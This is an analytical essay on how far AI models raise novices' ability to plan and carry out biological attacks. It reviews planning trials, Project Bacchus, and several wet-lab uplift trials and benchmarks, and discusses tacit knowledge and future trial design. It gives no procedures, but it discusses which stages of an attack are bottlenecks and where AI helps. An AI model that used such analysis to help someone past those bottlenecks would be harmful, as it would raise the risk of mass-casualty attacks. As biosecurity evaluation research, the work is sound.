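Even if outsiders could read every plan and every grade were right, someone would still have to carry out the plan. Mouton and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared planning such an attack to planning to win an Olympic medal. Many people could write a sensible training schedule, but almost none of them would win a medal.

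An attacker with a good plan must still get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work by hand, correct what goes wrong and avoid arrest. A plan can describe all of this, but its grade does not depend on whether the planner could do any of it. Livermore's physicists likewise never had to make any parts. According to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a textbook alone cannot teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one.

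Better plans can increase the number of successful attacks even when most people who have a workable plan fail to carry it out. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a difficult laboratory project. One in ten writes a workable plan, and one in twenty of those carries it out, so five succeed. If a chatbot raises the number of workable plans to 300, and the extra planners are equally skilled in the lab, 15 people succeed. That is three times as many, though the total is still small because the lab work is hard.

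The gain shrinks if the people who needed a chatbot to plan are also less skilled in the laboratory. If only one in fifty of the extra 200 succeeds, the total is nine. If the laboratory work is impossible for all of them, nobody succeeds, however many good plans there are. The gain therefore depends a lot on how hard the later steps are for the people a chatbot helps, and on whether it helps with those steps too.

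### Buying and building without notice

In about 1999 and 2000, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran Project Bacchus to test whether someone could build a small biological weapons plant without attracting attention. The team bought ordinary commercial goods, assembled the plant in Nevada and produced a harmless stand-in for a weapon, apparently without raising an alarm. Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed the project in the *New York Times* in September 2001.

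As at Livermore, one success showed that the task was possible, but not how likely other groups would be to manage it. The builders were professionals working for a government, and they would not have gone to prison if discovered. Suppliers and police probably also had less reason to be suspicious before the attacks of 2001. Nobody built a second plant from a worse plan, so Bacchus cannot show how much the quality of the plan mattered.

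Bacchus included buying and assembling the goods, a stage that later laboratory trials left out because their organisers supplied the equipment and materials. If that stage is as easy as Bacchus suggests, more of the difficulty must lie in the laboratory work.

### Two small laboratory trials

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people followed fairly basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group. When nearly everyone succeeds, a model has little room to help, which is the opposite of the floor effect in planning trials. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence about uplift, but better evidence that beginners can follow basic procedures without an expert beside them.

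*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a harder task that Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. They had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four.

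The totals after a second attempt are uncertain. The paper reports that four of five participants succeeded in the group with the model and three of five in the internet-only group. But it also reports that only one more internet-only participant succeeded on the second attempt, which would bring that group's total to two. Experts gave some guidance to participants who got stuck, so neither group's total shows what novices can do without help.

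The observations are perhaps more useful than the scores. In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it often told them to press a red button that their equipment did not have. An adjudicator reading a plan could not have known that the button was missing. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but some users said its long answers slowed them down.

### The trial with 153 novices

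The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger, with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items.

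Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. The other half had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before the groups were known. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on that task.

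Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in growing cells was statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). This result needs some caution because it is one of several comparisons and leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Those who stayed in one group may differ from those who stayed in the other.

People with models also got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models than of the group without them completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes this pattern as a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

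Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without models increasingly thought one would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### What does the interval allow?

The main result provides little evidence about uplift because so few people finished the core sequence. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

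They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, after seeing that the separate results were too sparse. They estimated that a novice with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the main outcome happens to have the same upper end, but it starts much lower.)

If 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at some task with only the internet, an effect of 1.42 means that about 28 would succeed with AI. The interval runs from 15 to 52, so the models could have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. The estimated chance that they helped at all is about 86%, which is below the usual standard for a finding but much better than even odds.

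The estimate depends on the assumption that a model's effects on different tasks are related, so that success at growing cells is evidence about success at producing a virus. If models help a lot with one task and mislead people in another, the average for a typical task may not describe either one.

Small gains could add up over a sequence of tasks, but it would be a mistake to multiply the gain for one task across a whole attack. The steps are probably not independent, since someone who manages one is more likely to manage the next. If three steps were independent and AI raised the chance of success at each by a factor of 1.42, it would raise the chance of completing all three by a factor of 1.42³, or almost 2.9. At the upper end of the interval for the single-task estimate, the combined increase would be 18-fold. Hong and colleagues estimated the effect on the core sequence directly and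 got only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### The same models on paper and on screen

Participants in the laboratory trial could use Claude Opus 4, the same model that produced the large gain in Anthropic's trial of written plans. Together, the two trials are the closest available substitute for a direct test of whether help with planning carries over to laboratory work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the company Scale AI and SecureBio, partly fills the gap between them. Novices answered difficult biology questions or solved biological problems on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models, while 47 people with technical training mostly did one longer task each. Participants could use several models from mid-2025, many of which were also available in the laboratory trial.

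Novices with models were right a little over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for novices without them. On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, novices with models beat the experts, who had the internet but no AI.

The study's headline figure, that models made novices "4.16× more accurate", is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracies. Odds compare successes with failures, so 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a large gain, and the interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

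| Outcome, with models from 2025 | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for a written acquisition plan (Anthropic, Opus 4) | 25% | 63% |
| Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks (Scale AI and SecureBio) | about 5% | over 17% |
| Success at growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completion of the core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

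AI appears to help less with laboratory work than with work on a screen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests from the two studies published in February that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is the most natural reading, but the studies differed in their participants, tasks and scoring. The laboratory estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a gain of two and a half times.

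One task in the Scale AI study, a long virology design problem, was an exception. Novices without models scored 58% and those with models 53%, which is no clear difference. The organisers had given all the novices a published paper explaining the underlying method. They suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, because nobody had to search for the key document. Some models also refused to help, and the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions. If the organisers are right about the paper, models may help with planning partly by finding the right source, which a patient attacker could eventually do without them.

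The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gain for written laboratory procedures. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", which again confuses odds with chances. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

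AISI also had a selection of AI-written procedures tested in a laboratory to check its feasibility scores, a check that graders of attack plans cannot make. This makes its scores more trustworthy than a grade based on opinion alone. The tests do not show that the novices who wrote feasible procedures could have followed them. Transformer also quotes AISI as saying that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. But some novices in Hong and colleagues' trial succeeded at hard tasks without one, so the statement alone is not evidence of uplift.

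### Why did so many novices fail?

Novices may have a low success rate in the laboratory because their technique is poor or because they are carefully following bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial to find out which. They looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants first had to work out which pieces to use and how to join them. Participants could do this step entirely on a computer.

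The laboratory work may have been less of an obstacle than the original count suggested. By that count, 56 people with models requested the right pieces and 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 21%. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29).

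Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 31 chose an approach that could not have worked, however skilful they were. Of the 29 with a workable approach, 17 failed and 12 (41%) succeeded. If a better model had given all 60 a workable approach and they had succeeded at the same rate, the number of successes would have risen from 12 to about 25.

That is probably too optimistic, because people who worked out the right approach may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If only 20% of the other 31 had succeeded, the total would have been about 18. Under either assumption, better advice would have helped, but most people would still have failed.

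The original trial supports the finding about bad advice. Hong and colleagues noted that the models frequently gave wrong answers about the DNA task, and that people with models requested supplies sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, said in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

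### Have the models of 2026 fixed the problem?

Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. This seems likely, but no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with a 2026 model, so the evidence comes from tests of the models without human participants.

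Those tests suggest that the models still make serious errors on complete projects. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for designing this type of DNA work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best but passed only 27% of the tasks that asked for a full procedure. It rarely lacked basic knowledge, and its failures usually came from errors that an experienced biologist would routinely catch.

Given ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once. This helps an expert much more than a novice, because the user has to recognise which attempt is right. Novices in the Scale AI study were poor at this kind of judgement. When they said they were completely certain of an answer, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without were right about 35% of the time.

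These findings are compatible, because a model can stop making the mistakes that spoiled one task in 2025 and still fail to produce a complete procedure reliably. The 2025 trial therefore probably understates how much today's models would help novices, though only another trial could measure by how much.

### How much does tacit knowledge protect us?

The argument about what novices can do in a laboratory is part of an older dispute about tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement that designers acquire from experience and from one another. They suggested that if a whole generation stopped designing bombs, some of this knowledge could disappear, and people would have to partly reinvent the weapon even if they still had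 the documents.

Two scholars made a similar case about biological weapons. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), argued that analysts pay too much attention to the spread of technology and too little to the skills and social setting that make it work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), studied past state and terrorist programmes and found that even well-funded ones struggled to use and pass on expertise. In her account, management and teamwork matter as much as hands-on skill. Aum Shinrikyo, which had millions of dollars but feared outsiders, fits this view well.

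Brent and McKelvey dispute the importance of tacit knowledge. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who did the complex chemical work for a bomb on his own. From this and other cases they identify factors that make a technical project succeed, and argue that language models can put those factors into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult step in producing a virus, and judged the guidance accurate.

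One successful bomber shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work. But he was making an explosive, and chemistry is less variable than living cells. He was also chosen as an example because he succeeded, and people who tried and failed are less well known. In their conversations with the models, Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could tell whether the answer was right. Participants in the 2025 trial had newer models, but many ended up with wrong advice.

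Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, make what seems a better argument, which is that people use one term for skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Running a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months to learn. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse would not require it. (Mak is also an author of the reanalysis of the 2025 trial.)

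The trials support Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Everyone in Anthropic's pilot did well. In the large trial, more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. YouTube was the most popular resource, which may help explain this result. Some skills that are hard to put into words are fairly easy to show on video, so they are less of a barrier than the word "tacit" suggests.

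The trials suggest that the barrier is real. After eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, about 94% of participants had not completed the core sequence. At least 17 people with a workable approach to the DNA task still failed at it, though a few of them may have run out of time. In another benchmark, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), models also did relatively badly on tasks that require intuition about which approach an expert would consider best.

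None of these trials tests Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claims about organisations, because each participant worked alone on a project that someone else had set up. The organisers of the large trial also analysed participants' DNA samples and returned the results within a day, so participants could tell whether they had gone wrong. A secret group might have much less reliable feedback, but it could work for longer than eight weeks.

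Both sides are therefore partly right, but about different skills. Lack of laboratory experience is a weak barrier to an attacker who needs only routine techniques and has time to practise. It is a much stronger barrier when the work is long, the failures are unfamiliar and nobody is available to explain them. Much of the disagreement is about which description fits an actual attack, and a trial with harmless materials cannot determine that.

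### What follows from a planning result?

If an attacker needs a workable plan and a model does not help people write one, then the model does not make attacks more likely by improving plans. A null result in a planning trial can show at most this, and only if the trial was large enough and its planners resemble attackers. It does not show that the model is harmless, because planning is not the obstacle for people who can already write a good plan from published research, as RAND's black cell apparently did.

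A positive result means more people may get past the planning stage. The chance of a successful attack then rises, unless the later steps are impossible for everyone the model helped. How much it rises depends on how many of those people have the skill, money and persistence to continue, which a trial that grades only plans cannot measure.

Even a large gain in laboratory skill might not lead to a proportional increase in attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the 2025 trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they thought that some outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who did not need a model, and that many people with the skill would never attempt an attack. Their judgement can't be checked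 against actual attacks, but it is one of the few numerical estimates of how gains in skill translate into attacks.

A model could also help someone carry out the plan. A planning trial doesn't measure this help because the trial ends when the plan is handed in. In Ng's comparison, an athlete gains little from a written schedule but a lot from a coach who watches every session and corrects mistakes. AISI reports that the best models of 2025 were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to solve problems in laboratory experiments. If a novice can use such help, a plan with several critical failures may be less reassuring than it looks, because the model could help correct them one at a time.

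Real laboratory results are messier than test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks because existing tests often use tidy images and charts selected for publication, while daily work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. Participants in the 2025 trial had access to models throughout, yet the measured benefit was modest. About 40% of them never showed a model a picture of their work, so many were not giving the models what they would need to coach them.

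Researchers could separate these two kinds of help by randomly assigning participants to four groups and giving them all the same harmless project. Half the participants would start from a plan that novices had written with a model, and half from a plan that novices had written with only the internet. Within each half, some participants would have a model in the laboratory and some would not. Comparing the two halves would show how much a better plan helps, and comparing the groups within each half would show how much a model helps during the work.

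Such a trial should use a task that a fair number of novices can finish, to avoid the problem Hong and colleagues had. If 30% would succeed without the help being tested and 45% with it, the trial would need about 320 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly twice as many as took part in 2025. It would need several times as many people to find out whether a good plan makes help in the laboratory more or less valuable.
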